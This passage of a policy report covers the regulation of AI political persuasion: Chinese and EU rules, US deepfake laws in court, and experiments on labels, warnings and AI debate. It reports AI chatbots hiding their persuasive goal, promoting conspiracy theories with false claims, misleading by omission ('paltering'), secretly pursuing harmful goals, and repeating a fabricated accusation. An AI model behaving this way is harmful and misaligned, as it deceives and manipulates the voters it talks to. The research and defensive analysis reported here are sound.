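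A rule like Article 19 is easier to enforce than the EU's ban. An inspector can open the app, try to end the conversation and check for messages pleading with her to stay. She doesn't have to prove that the app impaired anyone's judgement or caused significant harm. The emotional provisions are vaguer, and their effect depends heavily on which services they cover. Carnegie pointed out that the draft might apply only to companions or to virtually all chatbots. Xinhua describes the final measures as covering systems that simulate a human personality in "continuous emotional interactions", which suggests companions more than general assistants that are just polite.

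These measures, which are some of the strictest rules on chatbots, protect users of services in China, but Chinese companies also publish some of the world's best open-weight models. Someone abroad can download a DeepSeek or Qwen model and turn it into a manipulative companion without dealing with the Cyberspace Administration. People can also use these models to evade other countries' limits. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement who planned the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had experimented with both DeepSeek and Qwen.

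### Restrictions turned against dissent

A government that can punish harmful persuasion can also use that power against its critics, and China's rules make this easy. A chatbot that argued for Taiwan's independence would violate them even if its reasoning were honest. Its provider would have little hope of a fair appeal, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Developers therefore have good reason to train their models to avoid such subjects altogether. If they publish a model's weights, people who use it in other countries may also find that it avoids these subjects.

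A government inside the EU could also misuse a ban on manipulative AI against its opponents. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes how Orbán's campaign against media freedom included purges at Hungary's public broadcaster and charges of espionage and sedition against independent journalists. These measures had nothing to do with AI, but they show that an EU government was willing to use broadly worded offences against journalists. Each member state chooses the authorities that enforce Article 5 on its territory, so a government like Orbán's could appoint a loyal regulator and have it investigate an opposition party's chatbot for deceiving voters.

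Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that such a regulator would have to prove all four conditions, including significant harm, and that this would be difficult. An opposition chatbot that criticised the government's record on hospitals would fall far short of meeting them. If the case affected other member states, the Commission could review the decision. The Court of Justice, which no single government controls, interprets the law for the whole EU. By contrast, China's ban on undermining national unity is not narrowly defined, and a defendant there would not have an independent judge.

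This is a strong reply, but the requirement of significant harm that would protect the opposition's chatbot also protects the one that misled the nurse. If legislators removed the requirement so that they could ban one-sided political persuasion, a hostile regulator could much more easily ban criticism.

Courts can also be too slow. A regulator might order a party to switch off its chatbot three weeks before polling day and lose the case a year later. National law could reduce this danger by requiring a judge to rule on any such order within a few days and letting the chatbot run until then.

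## American election laws in court and the 2026 midterm campaign

Most American states now have laws on AI in elections, but few would affect the wealth-tax chatbot. They mainly regulate synthetic media, which are pictures, videos and recordings that make someone appear to do or say something they didn't. Federal judges have blocked several of the laws for restricting free speech, so campaigners faced few limits on AI persuasion before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

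### Why the laws cover fakes and not conversations

By September 2026, 33 states had laws on AI-generated election content, according to the abstract of a paper by Feilian Huang and Yujia Liu (Legal Theory Blog, *Huang & Liu on the First AI-Saturated Election*, 2026). Most require a label, and a minority ban some content. At the end of 2024, only 20 states had such laws, and two banned deepfakes even when they were labelled, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Political Deepfakes and Elections*.

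Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls gave legislators a vivid example to work from. A fake like this is much easier to define than manipulation in a conversation, because Biden either recorded the message or didn't. Defamation law also gave legislators a model for protecting people from false portrayals.

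Hawaii's law was one of the broadest. It covered ballot questions as well as candidates, and applied to "any information" made with AI or other digital technology. But the material had to depict a person doing or saying something they had not done or said. The chatbot that talked to the retired nurse did not depict anyone, so even this law would not have covered it.

Conversations are also harder to complain about. A misleading leaflet goes to thousands of homes, so the candidate eventually sees a copy. Only the nurse and the campaign have the transcript of her chat, and she doesn't know it leaves anything out.

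The table shows what five state laws restricted and where each stood in late September 2026.

| Law | What it restricted | Position |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election result | Blocked for the people who sued, with an appeal pending |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms that left up candidate deepfakes after users reported them | Blocked for X and Rumble, with an appeal pending |
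| Hawaii Act 191 | Realistic fakes that risked harming a candidate or changing votes | Struck down |
| Montana SB 25 | Unlabelled deepfakes of candidates or parties in the 60 days before voting starts | Blocked for one political committee and its treasurer |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Deepfakes made without the subject's consent and spread in the 90 days before an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result | In force |

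### How the courts judge these laws

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. If a law restricts speech because of its subject or message, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Outside commercial advertising, courts are usually just as strict with laws that compel speech, which force people to say something they would rather not, even if it is true.

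Speakers do not automatically lose this protection by lying. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned a man who falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as a general exception to the First Amendment. *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) traces the strong protection of false political speech to that decision. States can still punish fraud and defamation, but those offences typically require proof of actual harm.

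### California's two laws

AB 2839 banned audio and video that falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something, if a reasonable person would think it authentic and it was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral chances. It also covered faked footage of election officials and voting machines. Anyone who received such material could sue whoever made it or passed it on. Satirists could avoid the ban by adding a label.

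Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody campaign advertisement, was one of the people who challenged the law. Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked it on 2 October 2024, about five weeks before the presidential election, and issued a final ruling against it in August 2025.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that AB 2839 discriminated by subject, viewpoint and speaker. The law applied only to election topics, punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not equally false ones that flattered a candidate, and set looser rules for candidates and broadcasters than for everyone else.

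The state therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. Mendez agreed that deepfakes threaten elections, which California has a compelling interest in protecting. But he held that the state already had laws against defamation and invasions of privacy, and that it had not shown why fact-checking and public education would fail. California's expert had testified that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, a system on X in which users add corrections to misleading posts. The state had the burden of proof, so this disagreement counted against it.

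AB 2839's labeling requirement also failed in court. Mendez wrote that a compulsory label on parody "would kill the joke." The law also required such large lettering that in many videos the label would have filled the whole screen.

The judge also found the law too vague, because nobody can reliably predict whether a fake will hurt a candidate. An invented clip of Harris calling for open borders might lose her some votes and win her others, depending on who saw it. When the court asked whether the Harris parody broke the law, the state's lawyer took no position.

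The ruling suggests that a law might be safer from legal challenge if it covered only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or lies that actually cause intimidation. It could also let only candidates harmed by a fake sue over it. Such a law would still help against someone who sends voters to the wrong polling station, but it would leave most faked speeches to defamation law, which rarely produces a judgment before polling day.

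AB 2655 would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that this requirement conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The order protects X and the video site Rumble. Judge Mendez did not decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

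This ruling may matter more for AI persuasion than the one on AB 2839. Platforms are the most promising place to stop covert operators who run their own models, but a state apparently can't order a platform to remove those operators' fakes. Congress could change Section 230, but a federal removal law would face the free-speech objections that Mendez didn't need to consider.

### Hawaii's nine-month ban

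Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to distribute realistic fakes in reckless disregard of the risk that they would harm a candidate or change how people voted. The law applied for about nine months of each election year, from February until the general election. Labeled material was exempt, but a video's label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

Dawn O'Brien, who had about 7,500 Facebook followers, wanted to post AI-generated pictures of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels". She and the satirical website The Babylon Bee sued, and she told the court that she would keep the pictures to herself rather than add a label or risk punishment. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for them on 30 January, three days before the law was due to take effect again.

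The text of Act 191 treated fakes that help a candidate the same as fakes that harm one. The court thought the law would probably still discriminate in practice, because a candidate who benefits from a fake has no reason to sue over it.

The law was also very broad. It didn't define "digital technology", so it could have covered any small edit to a photograph. The state's lawyer conceded that it applied to private messages, even those seen by only one person. That would help officials act against personalised deception, but it would also let them investigate a joke between friends.

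As in California, the state lost mainly because the court thought milder options were available. Experts on both sides agreed that teaching people about politics and media would help them spot deepfakes. The state's expert objected mainly that this would take more resources than a ban. The court answered that a state can't restrict speech just because it is more efficient. Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about resilience applies here, since a judge can strike down a ban as unnecessary, but this ruling doesn't require the legislature to fund the lessons that are supposed to replace it.

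O'Brien's case also fits the evasion argument. O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with a modest following, was ready to give up legitimate satire to stay out of court, while the law would have had little effect on a Russian network.

### Montana's altered photographs

Montana's SB 25, which passed by wide margins in 2025, seemed milder. Its sponsor, Janet Ellis, said that it "just requires disclosure" (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026). It applied for 60 days before voting began and exempted satire. A lawyer for its opponents argued that the label was meant to discredit the message so thoroughly that candidates would not bother with AI (quoted in Lutey, *Federal Judge Blocks Montana's AI Campaign Ad Law*, 2026).

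The first serious test came in the spring of 2026, when a conservative committee called Accountability in State Government attacked Republican candidates in contested primaries with mailers. It altered photographs of the candidates to add pride flags and pronoun badges. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a lawyer's record of the case, one candidate complained on 20 April and the state's election regulator wrote to the committee nine days later, and the committee sued in May.

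The regulator, Chris Gallus, told the court in August that he would dismiss all three complaints because the mailers were satire, Hansen reports in *Political complaints pointing to new AI law dropped*. The primary had been in June, so even if he had decided the other way, the candidates would have had to wait until after voters chose their nominees.

The committee continued its lawsuit because it planned more mailers for the general election. On 16 September, Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against the committee. The law's definition of a deepfake included an "intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party, as PJ Media's *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026) notes. Watters objected that the law treated "identically deceptive media differently" depending on whether they damaged or promoted someone, according to the Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge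 says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The state replied that the definition also covered content meant to "otherwise deceive a voter", but this did not persuade her.

Deleting the words about reputation would remove the law's most obvious problem but might not save it, because Watters also held that it restricted speech based on its content and was not narrow enough. The Montana attorney general's office said voters deserve to know when AI-manipulated images are deceiving them and that it was considering its next steps, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026).

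Watters's order protects only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, because the Supreme Court has limited the power of federal judges to block a law for everyone. That limit favoured a group that could bring a lawsuit. During the general election, the committee could send unlabelled fakes, while the candidates it attacked still had to label theirs. One of its planned mailers showed Mary Ann Dunwell, a Democratic legislator, picking a cowboy's pocket.

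### Minnesota's delayed challenge

Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes is still in force. Mary Franson, a state legislator, asked the courts to suspend it, but a federal appeals court refused on 9 February 2026 because she had waited 16 months after it passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court did not decide whether the ban is constitutional, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) notes that the case continues.

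X has also challenged Minnesota's deepfake law. A judge rejected one part of the challenge because X had not shown that it had standing, meaning a real enough stake to sue, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. In September the state asked a judge to dismiss X's revised case, arguing that the company still faced no credible threat of prosecution, as Rothauser (2026) reports in *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The state might keep its law this way, but the law won't deter many people if nobody faces a credible threat of prosecution.

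### Whether any such law could work

Huang and Liu argue that state laws on AI persuasion face two separate obstacles, either of which could defeat them. Hawaii's law, Montana's law and California's AB 2839 failed on the constitutional one. Huang and Liu think the same principles would defeat most other states' laws, including many that only require a label.

Such laws may still survive in court. The rulings so far come from trial courts, and higher courts may disagree. Legislatures could also avoid some of the laws' flaws, such as rules that apply only to unflattering fakes. But the objection to compulsory labels will be hard to avoid through better drafting. California argued that its label resembled the long-established duty to say who paid for a political message, and Judge Mendez rejected the comparison.

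A rule requiring a campaign chatbot to identify its sponsor might do better in court. It would be closer to the traditional duty to disclose who sponsors a political ad, and a canvassing bot usually isn't producing satire that a disclosure would undermine. A court could still treat the requirement as compelled speech.

The technical obstacle is that officials cannot reliably identify AI content at scale. Huang and Liu consider three tools:

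- **Watermarks** are hidden signals that an AI system adds to its output. Someone who runs an open model can leave them out.
- **AI-text detectors** look for signs of machine writing but also flag innocent people.
- **Provenance records**, such as those of the C2PA standard, attach a signed history to a file. A screenshot of a picture doesn't carry the record with it.

Each tool works best on people who aren't trying to hide anything, and Huang and Liu conclude that the tools fail where they are most needed for enforcement.

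The difficulty of detecting AI content is a stronger objection to rules about anonymous text than to rules about fake candidates. Nobody in Montana needed a detector to identify the altered mailers, because the candidates knew they hadn't held those flags, and the committee responsible was known. If a foreign operator runs 500 fake voter accounts that argue about taxes, the posts depict no real person who could recognise the fake, and there is no known sponsor to question.

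Huang and Liu would shift the duties from speakers to the businesses that distribute their messages, and build up signals that help people judge what they see. They concede that duties on distributors also raise constitutional problems, so they narrow their proposal. Such duties can also conflict with Section 230, as AB 2655 shows.

### Texting voters without asking

American campaigns could use chatbots largely as they liked during the 2026 midterms. Firms such as Convos and Vector Political sell software that texts voters and responds for as long as they keep replying. Deepfake laws don't apply unless the chatbot sends a fake of someone.

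The main federal rule on campaign calls and texts is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which requires consent before anyone uses an autodialler to call or text a mobile phone. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited this requirement to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. Campaigns can therefore usually text people from a voter list without their consent. Political messages are also exempt from the national Do Not Call list.

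The rules are stricter for AI voices than for text. In February 2024, after the fake Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under the 1991 law, so automated calls that use one to reach mobile phones need prior consent. A campaign therefore needs permission to play a voter a 30-second AI recording but usually not to start an hour-long text conversation, although the conversation is probably much more persuasive.

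A few states have rules on bots. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. But the law covers automated accounts on websites and apps, so it probably does not apply to ordinary text messages.

Consent rules have a better record in court than deepfake laws. In 2020 political consultants asked the Supreme Court to strike down the ban on unwanted automated calls to mobile phones. The Court left the ban in place but removed an exception for calls about government debts, because the exception favoured one subject. A rule that applies to every message is much easier to defend than one that depends on what a message says.

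Such a rule also limits reach, which matters more than persuasive power in the earlier worked example. The Wisconsin group that texted 1.1 million undecided voters could not have done so if it had needed their permission. It could have texted people who had signed up, but most of them probably already supported its candidate. The rule would hurt honest campaigns, including small ones with no other way to find voters. A foreign operator could still ignore it, but would need phone numbers and a company willing to carry the texts.

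### Synthetic video from the parties

Huang and Liu report that party committees broadcast synthetic videos of opposing candidates during the 2026 campaign. Such videos are awkward to regulate. In October 2025, for example, the Republican committee for Senate elections published a video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying during a government shutdown that every day was getting better for his party. Schumer had said this to a reporter, but the footage was AI-generated.

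A law against invented footage would cover that video, but a law against false quotations would not, since a voter who read only the transcript would learn something true. The video adds Schumer's expression and tone of voice, which may be what persuades people.

Fakes can also concern the election itself. The registrar of Los Angeles County reported that people had used AI to alter footage of ballot counting in California's June 2026 primary to support claims of fraud, according to the Washington Examiner's *Prosecutors busted the Biden deepfake without an AI law. That's the point*. California wrote AB 2839 partly for such cases. Technically, the state could still enforce it against people who hadn't sued, but a judge had already found the whole law unconstitutional.

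The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in 2025, more than a year after the primary. The Washington Examiner piece argues that existing law was enough to deal with the calls, but the result was more mixed.

### The fake accusation against James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online in which a supposed student falsely accused James Talarico, the state's Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual abuse. It was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The network-analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to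 Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024.

Most covert operations that OpenAI has described reached far fewer people than this video. But watching it doesn't necessarily change a person's vote, and many of the viewers may not have lived in Texas. Suppose that a quarter of them were Texas voters and that one in a hundred of those switched from Talarico to his opponent. Talarico would lose about 2,100 votes and his opponent would gain as many, changing the margin by about 4,250. The close Texas Senate race of 2018 had a margin of about 215,000. The numbers for the video are invented, but its effect would have to be many times larger to decide even a race that close.

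The video's false claim could also reach voters through AI tools. The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several of these tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview above Google's search results all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention any such accusation.

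Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and used to run the American intelligence centre on foreign influence, attributes this to a "data void". When a claim is new, no reliable source has yet examined it, so a system that searches for information finds mostly the claim itself. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this without planning it. She wants AI companies to make their chatbots warn users when there is little evidence on a subject, as many search engines do.

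A false accusation may do more harm when a chatbot repeats it than in the original post. A viewer has some reason to doubt a video from an unknown account, but one who asks Gemini to check it gets what looks like confirmation. The propagandist also doesn't have to find an audience, jailbreak the model or instruct it to persuade.

The episode also challenges the courts' faith in counter-speech. Talarico was free to deny the accusation and had far more resources than most victims of a fake, but some voters could cast their ballots before a denial had reached the sources that chatbots use. A quicker correction by Google and Microsoft, which had both announced election safeguards in September, would have helped him, while broader permission for campaigns to use AI would have made little difference.

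### Who gained from permission

There is no good evidence that the two parties gained equally from these tools. Both had access to them, and Vector Political works for Democrats. The synthetic campaign media described here came from Republicans or a conservative committee and sometimes targeted other Republicans, but these cases are too few to show reliably who used such media most. Even equal use would not prove that both parties benefited equally, since a party more willing to mislead people can do more with the same software.

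These accounts also don't show how much AI changed the result. Huang and Liu's abstract appeared two weeks before polling day and Brandt wrote the evening before, so neither could measure an effect on votes. A good study would compare voters texted by a campaign's bot with voters the campaign had randomly chosen not to text. The firms that run the bots could arrange this fairly cheaply, but they have little reason to publish a disappointing answer.

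Storm-1516 owed little of its reach to permissive American law. It would have made its video whatever Congress or the Texas legislature allowed. But it did benefit because AI companies were free to answer questions about breaking news without first checking whether any reliable source existed. A rule about such checks would concern the accuracy of general assistants more than persuasion, and companies could comply without silencing any campaign.

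The laws on deepfakes came too late or did not fit the case. Texas's 2019 law covers deepfake videos that are meant to hurt a candidate or influence an election and are published within 30 days of the vote. It applies to fake footage of a real person, so it might not cover an invented student. Even if it did, a prosecutor would have had to find a defendant in Russia. X responded fastest, suspending the account within a day. It had also sued to stop California and Minnesota from enforcing their deepfake laws against it.

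## Tests of labels, warnings and counter-argument

Federal judges struck down deepfake laws partly because they expected education and counter-speech to protect voters, and a policy of broad permission depends on the same expectation. Recent experiments give it some support. Telling people that a message comes from an AI has almost no effect on how much it persuades them, but telling them that the AI is trying to persuade them can halve its influence. Hearing an equally capable AI argue the other side also helps people judge factual claims. The main difficulty is getting these warnings and counter-arguments to the people a covert persuader talks to.

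### Labels and disclosures of purpose

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that by about a tenth of a point, although 95% of the people who saw it believed it.

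In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations between 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI took effect. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" card and a banner that stayed up during the chat. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, whose card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

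The plain label probably failed because people already knew that they had talked to a chatbot. Even without a label, at least 98% knew. A label might be more informative on social media, where readers often can't tell who wrote a post. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes an earlier study in which labels on synthetic posts had little effect on how people engaged with the posts, although they changed what people believed about AI's involvement.

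If the wealth-tax campaign had shown the retired nurse its chatbot's instructions, she still wouldn't have seen the missing revenue estimate, but she might have asked whether there was one. This openness would have hurt the campaign, though, because people who read the instructions found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Campaigns therefore have a reason to describe their purpose vaguely, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures that are binding and open to audit. They also warn that people may get used to such notices and stop paying attention.

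Disclosure worked much less well when people were shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book, with a random fifth of the titles secretly designated as "sponsored". When a search engine put sponsored titles near the top, 22% of people chose one. When a chatbot tried to persuade them to choose one, 61% did. Warning people about the promotion and marking the sponsored titles lowered the figure only to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. The shoppers had little reason to resist, since a sponsored book was as likely to suit them as any other. They had less at stake than someone who learns that a chatbot has been set up to change her political views.

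The chatbots were less persuasive when they hid their intent than when they disclosed it. When the researchers told them to hide it, only 41% of people chose a sponsored book. But only 15% of those shoppers noticed any bias, so a persuader who fears exposure may accept being less persuasive.

### Warnings and prebunking

A general warning can be given without the persuader's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short text before they talked with an AI that tried to change their political views. The text explained that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the AI's effect by 48%. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no clear difference.

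In absolute terms, the reduction was only about 2 points on the agreement scale, compared with nearly 7 in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. People also read the warning shortly before the conversation, whereas a school lesson or public information campaign would have to work months later.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. But a reader can't learn from it whether the particular AI she is about to talk to is honest, and suspicion can also protect mistaken beliefs. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They first told some of the 2,144 participants that the model was biased against their party. The strongest version of this message made the corrections 28% less effective. The share of people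 who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

People who read the strongest message wrote more and argued harder, so they were not ignoring the chatbot. Citizens ought to be this sceptical of a propagandist, but here it kept some people from learning something true. A dishonest politician could also easily make an accurate chatbot less persuasive by calling it biased.

Prebunking is more specific than a general warning. It shows people a misleading claim or technique, with a rebuttal, before they encounter it elsewhere. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested it on 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 presidential election. Some voters read AI-written rebuttals of rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the electoral roll, and the rest read material on an unrelated topic. Everyone then read real articles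 that spread the rumours.

The rebuttals lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 10, and by 0.20 when the researchers asked again after the election. These effects were small, but larger among people who had paid attention to the material. A plain article worked about as well as a chatbot, so a small election office could publish rebuttals cheaply.

However, writing a rebuttal in advance requires knowing which rumour is coming. Nobody could have rebutted the false accusation against James Talarico before Storm-1516 invented it. Linegar and colleagues' results offer some hope, because their material also reduced belief in election rumours that it didn't mention.

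Teaching people to recognise manipulative techniques avoids the need to predict each rumour. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that such training helps people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. Most of that evidence comes from posts and articles. In the paper's own experiment with chatbots, briefing people on these techniques beforehand had no significant effect, but each group had only about 30 people.

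### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Much of the hope that AI can reduce false beliefs comes from a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why, and a chatbot responded to each person's reasons respectfully and with evidence. Their belief fell, and the effect lasted for weeks. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations build no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones, so people still need the chatbot each time.

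The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked with an AI that argued either for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved in the intended direction, on a scale from 0 to 100.

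| Model | Shift when arguing for the theory | Shift when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o as released | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. So a company can build a model that favours the truth, but three of the four companies whose newer models the researchers tested had not.

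An instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly affected its ability to debunk them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it never really tried, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did comply, it kept 64% of its usual effect by misleading people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". The chatbot that talked to the nurse did the same when it left out the lower revenue estimate. Fact-checkers who look at one claim at a time will find nothing wrong with such a conversation.

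Such an instruction is easy to leave out of a downloaded model, so it gives true beliefs no advantage when the people who most want to mislead use the model.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

If everyone had the same AI, honest persuaders would have an advantage if true positions were easier to argue for. They may be, because the honest side has more accurate evidence. Rand told Scientific American that a bot that runs out of accurate evidence starts making up claims. But a listener who can't check those claims during the conversation may find them as convincing as accurate ones.

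Costello and colleagues found that the truth had no consistent advantage on average when models were free to lie. People rated the AI without safeguards as more informative and less adversarial when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one. But large changes of mind were more common after debunking. The same AI moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it debunked a theory, and 7% when it promoted one.

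People are also poor at noticing that an adviser is always wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss some of them with an AI. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they followed a reliably accurate AI 67% of the time and a reliably wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, at least as often as the accurate one. True positions were more persuasive than false ones only among people who were already very confident in their answer.

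Voters rarely get such feedback. The nurse won't learn how much the wealth tax raises until years after the vote, and if voters reject the tax, she will never find out.

An AI arguing the other side can partly make up for the missing feedback. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and took questions, which raised the share of correct judgements from 63% to 70%. In other sessions, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time, and accuracy fell from 61% to 60%.

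The single adviser's results do suggest that truth has an advantage. The adviser changed people's minds 75% of the time when it argued for the truth with someone who had started out wrong, compared with 51% when it argued for a falsehood with someone who had started out right. The comparison is rough, because people who start out right may know more about the subject. Accuracy still didn't improve overall, partly because more people started out right than wrong, so more people could be misled than corrected.

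Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with a stronger model. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. People who read a debate chose the correct statement out of two 58% of the time, up from 41% beforehand. A single adviser produced no improvement. Guessing would give 50%, so the debate mostly corrected a misconception, and many people still chose wrong.

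The truth seems to have a modest but measurable advantage when people hear two equally capable AIs debate a factual question. That advantage also depends on a fair format. In debates between models on subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that the model speaking second had an edge, and a campaign would want that position. Many political disputes are also only partly about facts, so two AIs could settle how much the wealth tax would raise without settling whether it is fair.

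### People who never hear the reply

All these defences work only on people who encounter them. If a warning halves an AI's effect but reaches only three in ten of the people the AI talks to, the average effect falls by 15%. Debates are even harder to arrange. If two rival campaigns each talk with a randomly chosen tenth of voters, only a tenth of the people who hear one campaign will also hear the other. The overlap would be larger if both pursued the same undecided voters, but a covert operation has no declared rival trying to reach the same people.

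Corrections can be very effective when they arrive. After the AI without safeguards had promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief had risen by 13.6 points and now fell by 19.2, leaving people more sceptical than when they started. With *m* as the share of misled people who get the correction, the average rise that remains is:

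*remaining rise = 13.6 − 19.2m*

If 10% of people get the correction, the average rise is still 11.7 points. The average rise reaches zero when about 71% get it, but the other 29% remain as misled as before.

The experiment also gave the corrector advantages that few fact-checkers have. It could address the exact false claims each person had heard, it replied at once, and the researchers admitted the deception. An outside fact-checker can't see private conversations. It could still publish an article, but that may persuade less, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A platform could come closer to the experiment's conditions because it knows whom a fake account wrote to. After removing the account, it could tell those people what happened and offer a reply to the claims they read.

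The problem is smaller where persuasion happens in public. Anyone reading a Reddit thread can see the replies, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that social media users now call on AI in political arguments. True beliefs may also spread further than false ones after a conversation with AI. Costello and colleagues asked some participants to write a mock social media post before and after their conversation. After debunking, the share willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22. Claude and Grok, the models that promoted conspiracy theories most effectively, raised the share willing to publish a supporting post by only about 9 points, a rise that could be due to chance. People who come to believe a conspiracy theory may still be embarrassed to repeat it.

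### Assistants that flag manipulation

A personal assistant could solve much of the exposure problem, because it would already be present when a covert persuader started talking. Two research teams have built early versions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Some used an interface that named the manipulative tactics in the AI's replies, highlighted the wording and explained what the AI might be trying to achieve. This group's beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's goal.

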